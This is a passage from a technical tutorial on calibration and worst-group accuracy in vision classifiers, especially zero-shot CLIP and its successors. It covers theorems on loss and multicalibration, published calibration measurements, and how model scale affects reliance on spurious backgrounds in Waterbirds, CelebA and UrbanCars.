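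### How far the model applies to real classifiers

One assumption is that bird and background give independent evidence once the class is known. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted them onto separate scenes. The assumption is less reasonable for CelebA, where hair and face come from one photograph and the same lighting affects both.

The bell curve is a stronger assumption. *This tutorial demonstrates how to use the R package wevid* explains that the weight of evidence is roughly normal when it comes from many independent cues, each with a small effect. A bird's outline, bill and plumage might be such cues in most pictures. But some birds are unusually misleading, and some have the wrong label. These images could add confident errors that persist no matter how good the features are, so the true h might be higher than in the table.

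The values of d are at least plausible. If the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network was waterbirds on land, its 60% accuracy corresponds to d = 3.1. With that d, the model predicts an average accuracy of about 98% on the training mix, close to the network's 97.3%. But this agreement doesn't test the predicted confidences. The network classified every training image correctly with almost no loss, so it must have given nearly 100% to the true class even for the rare groups. An ideal classifier with d = 3.1 would not do that, so the network is probably more confident on new images than the model predicts.

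The model suits a linear probe best. A probe's logit is a weighted sum of the pretrained features, so if some features encode the bird and others the background, the probe adds their contributions much as Bayes' theorem does. It learns the weights from the Waterbirds labels, including the 3,498-to-56 imbalance on land. Replacing a small pretrained model with a larger one would raise d and leave the 4.13 unchanged. Strong regularization keeps the weights small, so the probe would give both bird and background less weight than the ideal classifier does. Fine-tuning learns from the same labels, so the same reasoning applies as long as the network doesn't memorize the training images.

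Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so the figure of 4.13 does not affect its predictions. A larger zero-shot model could have both better features for birds and a stronger link between gulls and the sea, and we cannot predict from the table how its confidence changes with scale.

### Why groups that share a true label are a special case

In the illustration, even the ideal classifier is badly calibrated on waterbirds on land, partly because of how the group is defined. A model's class probabilities are calibrated on a group if, among the group's images to which it gives a waterbird probability of p, a share p are waterbirds. In the group "waterbirds on land", that share is always 100%. To be calibrated, the model would have to give every image in the group a waterbird probability of 100%, which no imperfect classifier can do. Any doubt, however reasonable, counts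 as miscalibration.

Top-label calibration is also impossible within this group. A "landbird" prediction is always wrong here, so the model's confidence in it would have to be zero, but with two classes the predicted class always has a probability of at least 50%.

Ordinary ECE can miss calibration errors that cancel between predicted classes. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 100 waterbirds on land and gets 80 right. Its ECE within the group is zero, although its "waterbird" predictions are always right and its "landbird" predictions always wrong. Gupta and Ramdas found similar cancellation in a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with 50% to 60% confidence, average accuracy was close to the average confidence of 54.5%, but accuracy was about 20% when the model predicted one of the ten classes and about 90% when it predicted another. Across the four networks they tested,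 top-label ECE was often two to three times as high as ordinary ECE.

Ordinary ECE remains informative within a group that shares a label because it allows this cancellation. In the illustration, if the background and the class frequencies together favored neither class, b would be zero. Predictions made with 90% confidence would then be correct 90% of the time in every group, at any d. For the ideal classifier, ECE among waterbirds on land therefore measures how strongly the background and the class frequencies together favor "landbird", and a high value does not result simply from the group containing a single class.

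A group defined by the attribute alone, such as all images on land, contains both classes, and an imperfect model can be calibrated on it in every sense. The background-only classifier is calibrated on land and water images, as long as they come in the training proportions. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) mention this kind of predictor, which gives everyone in a group the group's average. They call it pathological because it is calibrated on every group without being a good predictor.

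An imperfect model that is calibrated on both backgrounds must treat the same kind of bird differently on land and on water. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied scores such as a defendant's estimated risk of being arrested again. They proved that a score calibrated within each of two groups can have the same average in both groups for people with the same true outcome only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. If the two backgrounds are the groups, the outcome is being a waterbird, which is true of 1.6% of training images on land and 85.2% on water. An imperfect classifier that is calibrated on both backgrounds must therefore give waterbirds, landbirds or both a different average score on land than on water. The background-only classifier is the extreme case, since it gives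 a waterbird a waterbird probability of 1.6% on land and 85.2% on water.

Liu and colleagues put a lower bound on this difference for an ideal classifier. The bound is the product of two factors: how much the outcome's frequency varies between groups, and how much uncertainty about the outcome remains given everything the model sees. Better features reduce the second factor. If the bird's class is certain from its appearance, the second factor is zero, and so is the bound.

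### What low training loss guarantees

Two theorems seem at first to contradict the examples above, because they derive calibration on groups from low loss alone. In the first, Liu and colleagues compare a model's loss, L, with L*, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows both the input and the group. For squared loss, they prove that the average gap between the model's probability and the true frequency in group a is at most

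2 × √((L − L*) / P(a))

where P(a) is the group's share of the data. If the excess loss is 0.001, the limit is 7 percentage points for land images, 12 for water images and 59 for a group with 1.2% of the data. A model can therefore have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be badly calibrated on a rare group.

The theorem still holds if "waterbirds on land" counts as a group, but its limit is then uninformative. The group's name includes the true label, so the ideal predictor has zero loss (L* = 0) and all of the model's loss is excess loss. The background-only classifier has a squared loss of 0.044 on the training mix, so the formula gives a limit of 3.9, but the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

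Liu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using a dataset of 48,842 people. As they added training examples, the loss fell, and the extra information that a person's race gave about income once the score was known fell to almost zero. The difference in average score between groups with the same true income did not shrink. More data made a given score correspond to nearly the same chance of high income in each group, but it did not make the model equally good at recognizing high earners in each.

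The second theorem is more ambitious, because it does not require the model's loss to be anywhere near that of an ideal predictor. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider a whole family of groups at once. A group belongs to the family if a network with s nodes can pick it out from the image and the model's prediction. Such a small network is called an auditor. Let c be the auditor's output, between −1 and 1, f the model's probability of "waterbird", and y the truth, coded as 1 or 0. The model is multicalibrated with tolerance γ if

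|E[c × (y − f)]| ≤ γ

for every auditor, where E is the average over the data distribution. When c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means that the model's average probability in the group is close to the true frequency. Since c can also depend on the prediction, an auditor can check each level of confidence separately.

The theorem holds for any s and any δ > 0, and for all but at most (s + 2)/δ values of n. If a network with n nodes has an expected squared loss within ε of the lowest that n nodes can achieve, it is multicalibrated with a tolerance of √(δ + ε).

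To prove this, suppose an auditor finds a violation of size β. Adding β × c to the model's output lowers the squared loss by at least β². The corrected model is also a neural network, with s + 2 more nodes. For most network sizes, those extra nodes can't help much. The lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or below, never rises as networks grow and never goes below zero, so it can drop by more than δ only a limited number of times. At every other size, the original network's loss is already within δ + ε of the lowest the larger network could reach, so β² is at most δ + ε. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use.

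For auditors with 1,000 nodes, a tolerance of 0.01 and ε = 0, the theorem allows up to about 10 million unlucky sizes. The tolerance limits the product of a group's average gap and its share of the data, so the limit on the gap itself is the tolerance divided by that share. A tolerance of 0.01 limits the average gap to 1.3 points on land images, but only to 86 points in a group that makes up 1.2% of the data.

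The theorem concerns networks that come close to the best possible loss on the true data distribution. It does not show that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such networks from a limited number of images. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that networks become fair without deliberate effort. They also knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Researchers have measured average calibration in many large models, but it is a much weaker property.

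The theorem also doesn't protect groups defined by the true label, because an auditor is given the image and the prediction but not the label. It can check the model on all land images, or on land images whose birds have webbed feet, but to check it on waterbirds on land, the auditor would have to identify them from the image. If a small auditor could do that reliably, the theorem would require a large, well-trained network to do so too, and the network would make few errors on them. The theorem therefore allows many errors only on waterbirds that no small auditor can reliably tell from landbirds.

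The change in the group mix is a separate limitation, and it applies even when an auditor can identify the groups perfectly. The theorem assumes the same distribution for training and checking, and takes its average E over it. Given only a land background, the correct log-odds of "landbird" are 4.13 on the training mix and log(2,255/642), or 1.26, on the balanced test set. An ideal classifier trained on Waterbirds therefore overstates the log-odds of "landbird" by 2.88 on every land image in the test set, however well it recognizes birds. When it predicts "landbird" on land with 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time on the training mix and 52% of the time on the test set.

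## What calibration studies of large pretrained models have measured

CLIP's reputation for trustworthy confidence comes from measurements of ECE over whole test sets. Most use ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and altered or newly collected versions of it. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of ten years earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse, and calibration could deteriorate even while the error rate fell. If that pattern had continued, larger models would have made fewer errors but placed more unwarranted confidence in their predictions. The first large study to include CLIP tested whether it had continued.

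### Model size and the amount of pretraining data

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper from a team at Google, checked whether the pattern still held. It tested 180 models from 16 families, including Vision Transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. CLIP classified the images zero-shot, while the other models were trained on ImageNet's labels. The 79 test sets were 40,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 75 corrupted versions of them (15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths) and three separate collections. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50. The team used another 10,000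 ImageNet images to fit a temperature for each model.

The 2017 pattern held only weakly on ordinary ImageNet images, where the larger models in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. A large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. On corrupted images, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. Their ECE rose more slowly as the corruption grew stronger, especially after temperature scaling.

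More pretraining images made BiT models more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of two BiT models on ImageNet was:

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 (26 million parameters) | BiT-R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

These models also differ in how long Google pretrained them. The team therefore trained more models, varying only the number of images or only the number of training steps. The number of images again had little consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining cut the error rate of BiT-R101x3 from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

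Even if ECE stays constant as the number of pretraining images grows, the confidence of the remaining errors can change. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, so both have an ECE of zero. The first has 95% confidence on half of its images and 60% on the other half. Per 100 images, it makes 2.5 errors at the higher level and 20 at the lower one. Its error rate, e, is 22.5%, and h, the share of its errors made with confidence above 90%, is 11%. The second model has 95% confidence on 80 images and 60% on 20. It makes 4 errors at the higher level and 8 at the lower one, so e falls to 12% but h rises to 33%. The confident-error rate, which is the share of all images misclassified with confidence above 90%, also rises, from 2.5% to 4%.

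The Google team reported that CLIP was well calibrated given its accuracy, and much of the model's reputation comes from this finding. But the study lists only two CLIP models, with 26 and 88 million parameters. They differ in architecture as well as size, so comparing them shows very little about how CLIP's confidence changes with scale.

### What the abstention costs compare

The study's calculation of abstention penalties appears to be direct evidence on whether fewer errors or less confident errors matter more. In the pair described earlier, the more accurate model usually had the lower penalty, but the two models differed far more in accuracy than in ECE. In a more evenly matched pair, a ResNeXt pretrained on social media images with their hashtags had an error rate 3 percentage points lower than a ViT's, while the ViT's ECE was 0.03 lower. The ResNeXt still had the lower penalty in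 most practical settings. Across eight pairs, tested on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, the better-calibrated model had the lower penalty in only a few cases, at very high abstention rates.

The way the team set up the comparison explains much of this. The cost per image is

(cost of an error × share of images accepted and wrong) + (cost of abstaining × share of images rejected)

and the team compared two models at the same abstention rate. The second term is then equal for both, and the cheaper model is simply the one that accepts fewer wrong predictions. A model with fewer errors to begin with has a head start. The two ViTs above make 19.4 and 11.8 errors per 100 images. If both abstain on ten images, the smaller model needs at least eight errors among its ten to come out ahead, even if the larger model's ten contain none.

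So the comparison is good evidence that a small advantage in ECE rarely makes up for a clear disadvantage in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about confident errors, because it doesn't penalize a model whose confidence is uniformly too high. If a model adds the same excess to every prediction, the ten least confident images in a hundred are still the same ten, but more errors pass a 90% threshold that an operator fixed in advance. The calculation also pools all images, so a model can do better overall even if its accuracy on one group falls when it abstains.

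### Zero-shot CLIP in wider tests

The favorable result for CLIP did not hold for every CLIP model. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models, 51 of them zero-shot and 32 fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 ImageNet models that had never learned from captions. The zero-shot models were not consistently better calibrated than the other models. Their calibration varied with their training data, and models trained on OpenAI's own captioned images clustered separately from those trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. Models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million images were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models. The Google team's favorable result came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data.

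CLIP's advantage reappeared after temperature scaling. Tu and colleagues fitted each temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images. The zero-shot CLIP models were then better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, including fine-tuned CLIP, on both the remaining ImageNet images and the shifted datasets. Much of the initial miscalibration must therefore have come from confidence that was too high or too low overall, which a single temperature can correct.

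An extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), allows a comparison of two sizes of zero-shot CLIP pretrained on the same data. The image network has about 87 million parameters in ViT-B/16 and about 300 million in ViT-L/14. Each dataset's name includes its approximate number of images, and the results are averages over ImageNet and its shifted versions.

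| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: ECE before / after temperature scaling | ViT-L/14: accuracy | ViT-L/14: ECE before / after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 61% | 0.13 / 0.05 | 68% | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 0.09 / 0.08 | 76% | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| LAION-2B | 64% | 0.13 / 0.05 | 72% | 0.11 / 0.04 |
| DFN-2B | 70% | 0.12 / 0.07 | 78% | 0.07 / 0.04 |

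The larger model is 7 to 9 percentage points more accurate in every row, but the difference in calibration is less consistent. Before temperature scaling, the larger model's ECE is higher in one row, equal in one and lower in two. After scaling, it is lower in three rows and slightly higher in the fourth. Pretraining on five times as many LAION images lowered the ECE of the larger model but not of the smaller one.

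The choice of images had at least as much effect as their number. MetaCLIP-400M is about as large as LAION-400M, but its makers used metadata to select and balance the images. A ViT-B/16 trained on MetaCLIP-400M has a lower ECE than one trained on LAION-400M before temperature scaling (0.09 against 0.13), but a higher ECE after it (0.08 against 0.05). Comparing the two models' ECE without temperature scaling would therefore favor the one whose confidence is harder to correct.

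Prompt wording had a modest effect on ECE in these tests. With seven sets of prompts, several written by language models, ViT-B/16 had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.07.

Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated. They tested nine models, none trained by OpenAI, and averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over three datasets. The seven models trained on LAION had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.07. The other two, ResNet-50 models trained on only 12 and 15 million captioned images, had an ECE of about 0.27. The models also differ in architecture and in the source of their images, so this gap can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

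A cleaner comparison keeps the architecture and the source fixed and moves from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images:

| Model | Images | ECE without temperature scaling | ECE with a temperature fitted on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 0.063 | 0.022 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 0.047 | 0.030 |
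| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 0.032 | 0.024 |

Training on more images reduces expected calibration error (ECE) in all three architectures before temperature scaling, but increases it in two of the three afterward. The additional images seem to improve mainly the overall level of confidence, which an operator could also adjust with temperature scaling.

The temperatures that Levine and colleagues fitted on ImageNet also worked on tasks with 10 to 397 classes, and a single temperature per model worked across different prompts. The best temperatures for the two models they plot are around 1.35 and 1.55, so both models were overconfident. These corrections are mild and would lower the 95% confidence in "landbird" for the gull in the forest to 90% and 87%, respectively.

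### Later models and their confidence scales

The scores of some newer models need more care before they can be read as confidence. SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, learns to judge each image-text pair separately. It uses a sigmoid function to convert each pair's similarity into a score between 0 and 1, so the scores for a set of classes need not add up to 1.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) shows the problem with using SigLIP's own scores without a softmax. One method in the paper lists the most likely classes until their probabilities reach a chosen total. On ImageNet, its lists averaged 568 of the 1,000 classes with SigLIP's own scores and about five after a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. The opposite mistake is to apply a softmax to the cosines without a multiplier, which makes CLIP and SigLIP appear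 to give every class nearly the same probability, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026).

Studies disagree on whether SigLIP is worse calibrated than CLIP, probably because they set the temperature differently. *Language as a Label* (2025) compared SigLIP with OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, two models trained with CLIP's softmax loss, on a small set of photographs of everyday postures. SigLIP had the poorest calibration when all three shared one temperature. Tu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model, which lowered SigLIP's ECE from 0.07 to 0.04 (ViT-L/16) and CLIP's from 0.06 to 0.05 (ViT-L/14). ViTamin-L, another image-text model, was the most accurate in their comparison, at 79%, but its ECE was still 0.17 after scaling, down from 0.21.

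Some recent models that finish their training on ImageNet labels are underconfident, whereas Guo and colleagues described overconfidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA with three older models and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. The amount of pretraining data does not explain the difference, because both models were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021.

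Underconfidence can make a model look robust. Shifted images usually lower accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts underconfident moves closer to calibration as the images get harder. On ImageNet-V2, the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The Google team had seen the same effect in one model family in 2021 and suspected label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the true class below 100%. After temperature scaling, the effect disappeared and that family's ECE rose with corruption strength, as it did for the other families.

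At a fixed threshold, an underconfident model makes few confident errors, but the threshold also rejects many of its correct predictions. Hekler and colleagues found that correcting the underconfidence can worsen calibration on corrupted images. For EVA, a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet images raised the ECE by 0.018 on strongly corrupted images and by 0.034 on the most corrupted ones. By contrast, Tu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ImageNet also lowered zero-shot CLIP's ECE on ImageNet-A. One plausible reason is that zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labels, so its confidence on ImageNet is not unusually well matched to its accuracy.

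The underconfident models also lost their apparent robustness when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on medical images. On photographs of skin lesions, stronger corruption again raised both the error rate and ECE, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the earlier behavior to the training, particularly the extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than the architecture. They did not test which part of the training was responsible.

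### Calibration after tuning CLIP on a task

The two versions of the study by Tu and colleagues contradict each other on how fine-tuning affects calibration. In the first, they write that fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have higher accuracy and "lower calibration error", under a heading that calls this a trade-off, although improving both would not be one. In the extended version, they write "increased calibration error", which matches their table of key findings. The second wording is correct, at least before temperature scaling and for most models. Measurements by other groups also support it. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024), linear probes and small added networks mostly have a higher ECE than the zero-shot model they start from.

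How much calibration error grows depends on the fine-tuning method. Tu and colleagues found only slight increases for LP-FT and WiSE-FT, two methods meant to preserve the pretrained model's robustness. LP-FT trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, and WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. Temperature scaling removed the increase for both. Models trained with FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's original image-text loss, remained overconfident even after scaling.

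Many users tune only the prompt. They replace its words with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class and leave the pretrained weights alone. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured three such methods with CLIP ViT-B/16. They tuned on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets, using 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. The average ECE was:

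| Model | Classes used in tuning | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| CoOp | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| KgCoOp | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| MaPLe | 0.032 | 0.058 |

CoOp, the simplest of the three methods, raised accuracy on the classes used in tuning from 69.5% to 81.0%, and its confidence on those classes tended to be too low. On new classes, which were left out of the tuning, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3% and confidence tended to be too high. Tuning therefore increased both the number of errors on the new classes and the model's confidence in them.

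Tu and colleagues had found that CoOp preserves CLIP's calibration. The results on ImageNet alone explain how both findings can hold. On the ImageNet classes used in tuning, CoOp's ECE was 0.017, close to the zero-shot model's 0.015. On the other ImageNet classes, it was 0.107, compared with 0.021 for the zero-shot model. A team that checks calibration only on the classes it tuned on would miss this higher error.

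Sharifdeen and colleagues also sort the errors on new classes by confidence, which most calibration studies don't do. Many errors had high confidence after ordinary training. This was also true when the researchers added a term that rewards a wide margin between the best class and the runner-up, since a wider margin on a wrong prediction means more confidence in the wrong class. Fewer errors had high confidence when they also kept the average and spread of the class text embeddings close to the original CLIP's.

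In two further studies, confidence changed while the number of errors stayed the same. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked MaPLe through its training on photographs of cars. Accuracy on the classes used in tuning levelled off, but the model's outputs kept moving away from those of the original CLIP, and ECE rose as they did. Calibration was best before accuracy stopped improving.

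Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, tested methods that adapt CLIP to each new image or stream of images without labels. To separate errors from confidence, they looked only at the ImageNet-A images whose predicted class did not change after adaptation, so the adapted model makes the same errors on them as the zero-shot model. For four methods, these images made up 61% to 90% of the test set.

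| Method | Images with the same prediction | Rise in mean confidence (percentage points) | Rise in ECE on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 | 0.105 |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 | 0.203 |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 | 0.086 |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 | 0.192 |

So two systems built on the same pretrained model can make the same mistakes with very different confidence. The rise in mean confidence is averaged over correct and wrong predictions, and the table does not show how much of it came from the wrong ones. Anyone comparing models of different sizes needs models that were adapted in the same way, because otherwise a difference in confidence may come from the adaptation and not from scale.

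### Images and groups missing from these tests

None of these studies reports how confident models are in their errors on each group, and a small group barely affects average ECE. If a model went from right to wrong on every waterbird on land, with its confidence unchanged, its ECE on the Waterbirds training mix would rise by at most 0.012. Ordinary models in these studies differ by similar amounts: 0.007 between the two ViTs above, and up to 0.0075 between BiT-R101x3 models with different pretraining data.

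The closest thing to a breakdown by group is a breakdown by class. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* also examines, for each class, how often the lists of likely classes contain the right one. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the lists for the worst class almost never contained it. Pooling similar classes to get larger samples did not help. Failures in a minority group are even harder to detect, because the group is a small part of a class that may look fine as a whole.

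Most of the shifted test sets also leave the usual pairing of object and background unchanged. Blur affects a gull and the sea behind it equally. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's method of collecting photographs, so it probably repeats the same associations. Drawings mainly change the style. ImageNet-A may well contain many misleading backgrounds, but its makers selected images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, whatever the reason.

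ObjectNet, one of the datasets that Tu and colleagues used, is an exception because its makers deliberately varied the background, rotation and viewpoint of household objects to break such associations. But the calibration results do not separate usual from unusual backgrounds, so they cannot show whether models are more confident in their errors when the background is misleading. Tu and colleagues did have labels for ImageNet images in which the background stands out. They measured accuracy on those images, where CLIP followed the same trend as other models, but they did not calculate calibration error.

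## Testing whether a larger pretrained model still relies on the spurious attribute

Several teams have tested large pretrained models group by group. They measured e, the share of a group's images that a model gets wrong, and did not record confidence. Their results can show whether a shortcut misleads larger models less often, but not how confident those models are when it does.

### How to run a zero-shot group test

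The prompts have to describe the classes without naming the spurious attribute. For hair color in CelebA, Sarridis and colleagues used prompts such as "a photo of a person with golden hair", which don't mention gender. The tester classifies every test image with the same prompts and computes the accuracy for each group.

Worst-group accuracy alone can mislead. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models on Waterbirds before any task training:

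| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

Comparing groups that share a label shows that the larger model relies less on the background. With the smaller model, the ResNet-50, the wrong background lowers accuracy by 49 points for landbirds and 33 for waterbirds. With the larger ViT-L/14, it lowers accuracy by 9 and 22 points. The ViT-L/14's worst group is still 11 points less accurate than the ResNet-50's because the ViT-L/14 tends to predict "landbird" on any background. It gives that label even to 44% of waterbirds on water.

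A zero-shot classifier can easily favor one class, because nobody has adjusted the balance between its prompts. If the landbird prompt lies slightly closer to every bird picture, accuracy rises for landbirds and falls for waterbirds, whatever the background. A tester measuring reliance on the background should therefore compare accuracy on land and water backgrounds separately for each type of bird.

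The balance depends on the wording of the prompts, which probably explains much of the disagreement between published results. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré) reports a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% for CLIP's ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.9% for a ResNet-50 and 83.6% for a ViT-L/14. The larger model is 11 points better than the smaller one in that test, but Yang, Nushi and colleagues found a higher-resolution version of the larger model 11 points worse. For waterbirds on land, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for an OpenAI CLIP model, about twice the 34.0% in the table.

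Telling the model to ignore the spurious attribute has little effect on Waterbirds but helps more on CelebA. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) added this instruction to the prompts for a ViT-L/14, and worst-group accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 77.7% to 86.7% on CelebA. Other methods, such as the density-based one in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), correct the scores without changing the prompts.

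To measure the effect of size, the tester also has to compare models that differ only in their number of parameters. Public models rarely do, because larger ones are often newer and have different pretraining images, a higher input resolution or smaller patches (a ViT-L/14 divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide). To measure the effect of pretraining data, the tester keeps the network fixed and changes only the images.

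### What the first tests found

In 2022, Zhang and Ré tested 11 pretrained models on nine datasets and found gaps of up to 80.7 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy. The largest gap came from a dataset whose groups are different kinds of animal within one class, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape", and did not involve a spurious attribute. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the gap was 55.6 points on Waterbirds but only 7.9 on CelebA. Yang, Nushi and colleagues left CelebA out of their study because CLIP was no less accurate on blond men. A shortcut that misleads models trained on a dataset may hardly affect a model that wasn't trained on that dataset's labels.

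Yang, Nushi and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that CLIP had learned in pretraining. They used an object detector to identify objects in ImageNet photographs, then compared the ResNet-50's accuracy on images of a class with and without each object. For baby pacifiers, accuracy was more than 60 points lower when no baby was in the picture, and CLIP often chose "water bottle" instead. For can openers, accuracy was 45 points lower when no can was in the picture. Some of the difference may have other causes, since photographs without a baby may also show the pacifier from another angle or at another size.

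CLIP recognizes the spurious attribute very well. When Setlur and colleagues had the ViT-L/14 model classify the background in Waterbirds images instead of the bird, it was right on 96.3% of images on average and 90.6% in the worst group. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) plots CLIP's image embeddings in two dimensions and shows that the Waterbirds images separate more clearly by background than by bird.

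Setlur and colleagues then compared CLIP models from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14. With larger models and more pretraining data, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank when the models classified the background, but stayed the same or grew when they classified the bird. They conclude that scale does not make zero-shot models more robust. An unchanged gap can still mean fewer errors, because if average accuracy rises by two points, worst-group accuracy does too.

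To explain their results, Setlur and colleagues analyze a simplified mathematical model of contrastive pretraining, the method behind CLIP. When class and background are strongly correlated in the pretraining data, the image embedding gives more weight to the background, and the text embeddings for class and background become almost identical. They prove that such a model does worse than chance on images whose class and background disagree, even with unlimited pretraining data. Their ViT-L/14 correctly classified 59% of the images in its worst group, so either the correlations in CLIP's data must be weaker than the proof assumes, or CLIP must learn more about birds than the simplified model can.

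### Model size in a comparison of 194 models

In the largest study of this question, from July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. They then calculated the rank correlation between each model property and accuracy. This correlation is 1 if ranking the models by the property and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

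| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of pretraining images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.05 is not significantly different from zero. ImageNet accuracy also predicts performance on UrbanCars poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Three models that score between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet have worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

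These correlations mix the effects of everything that differs between the models. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets in which the models differ only in network size, giving 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was better in 10 pairs and worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

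Two of the sets show how irregular the UrbanCars results are. The sizes run from smallest to largest.

| Set | Size | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | L | 75.2% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| | H | 77.9% | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| | g | 77.5% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| | bigG | 80.1% | 87.6% | 78.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | B | 79.3% | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| | L | 82.3% | 85.5% | 34.4% |
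| | gopt | 84.5% | 85.9% | 50.4% |

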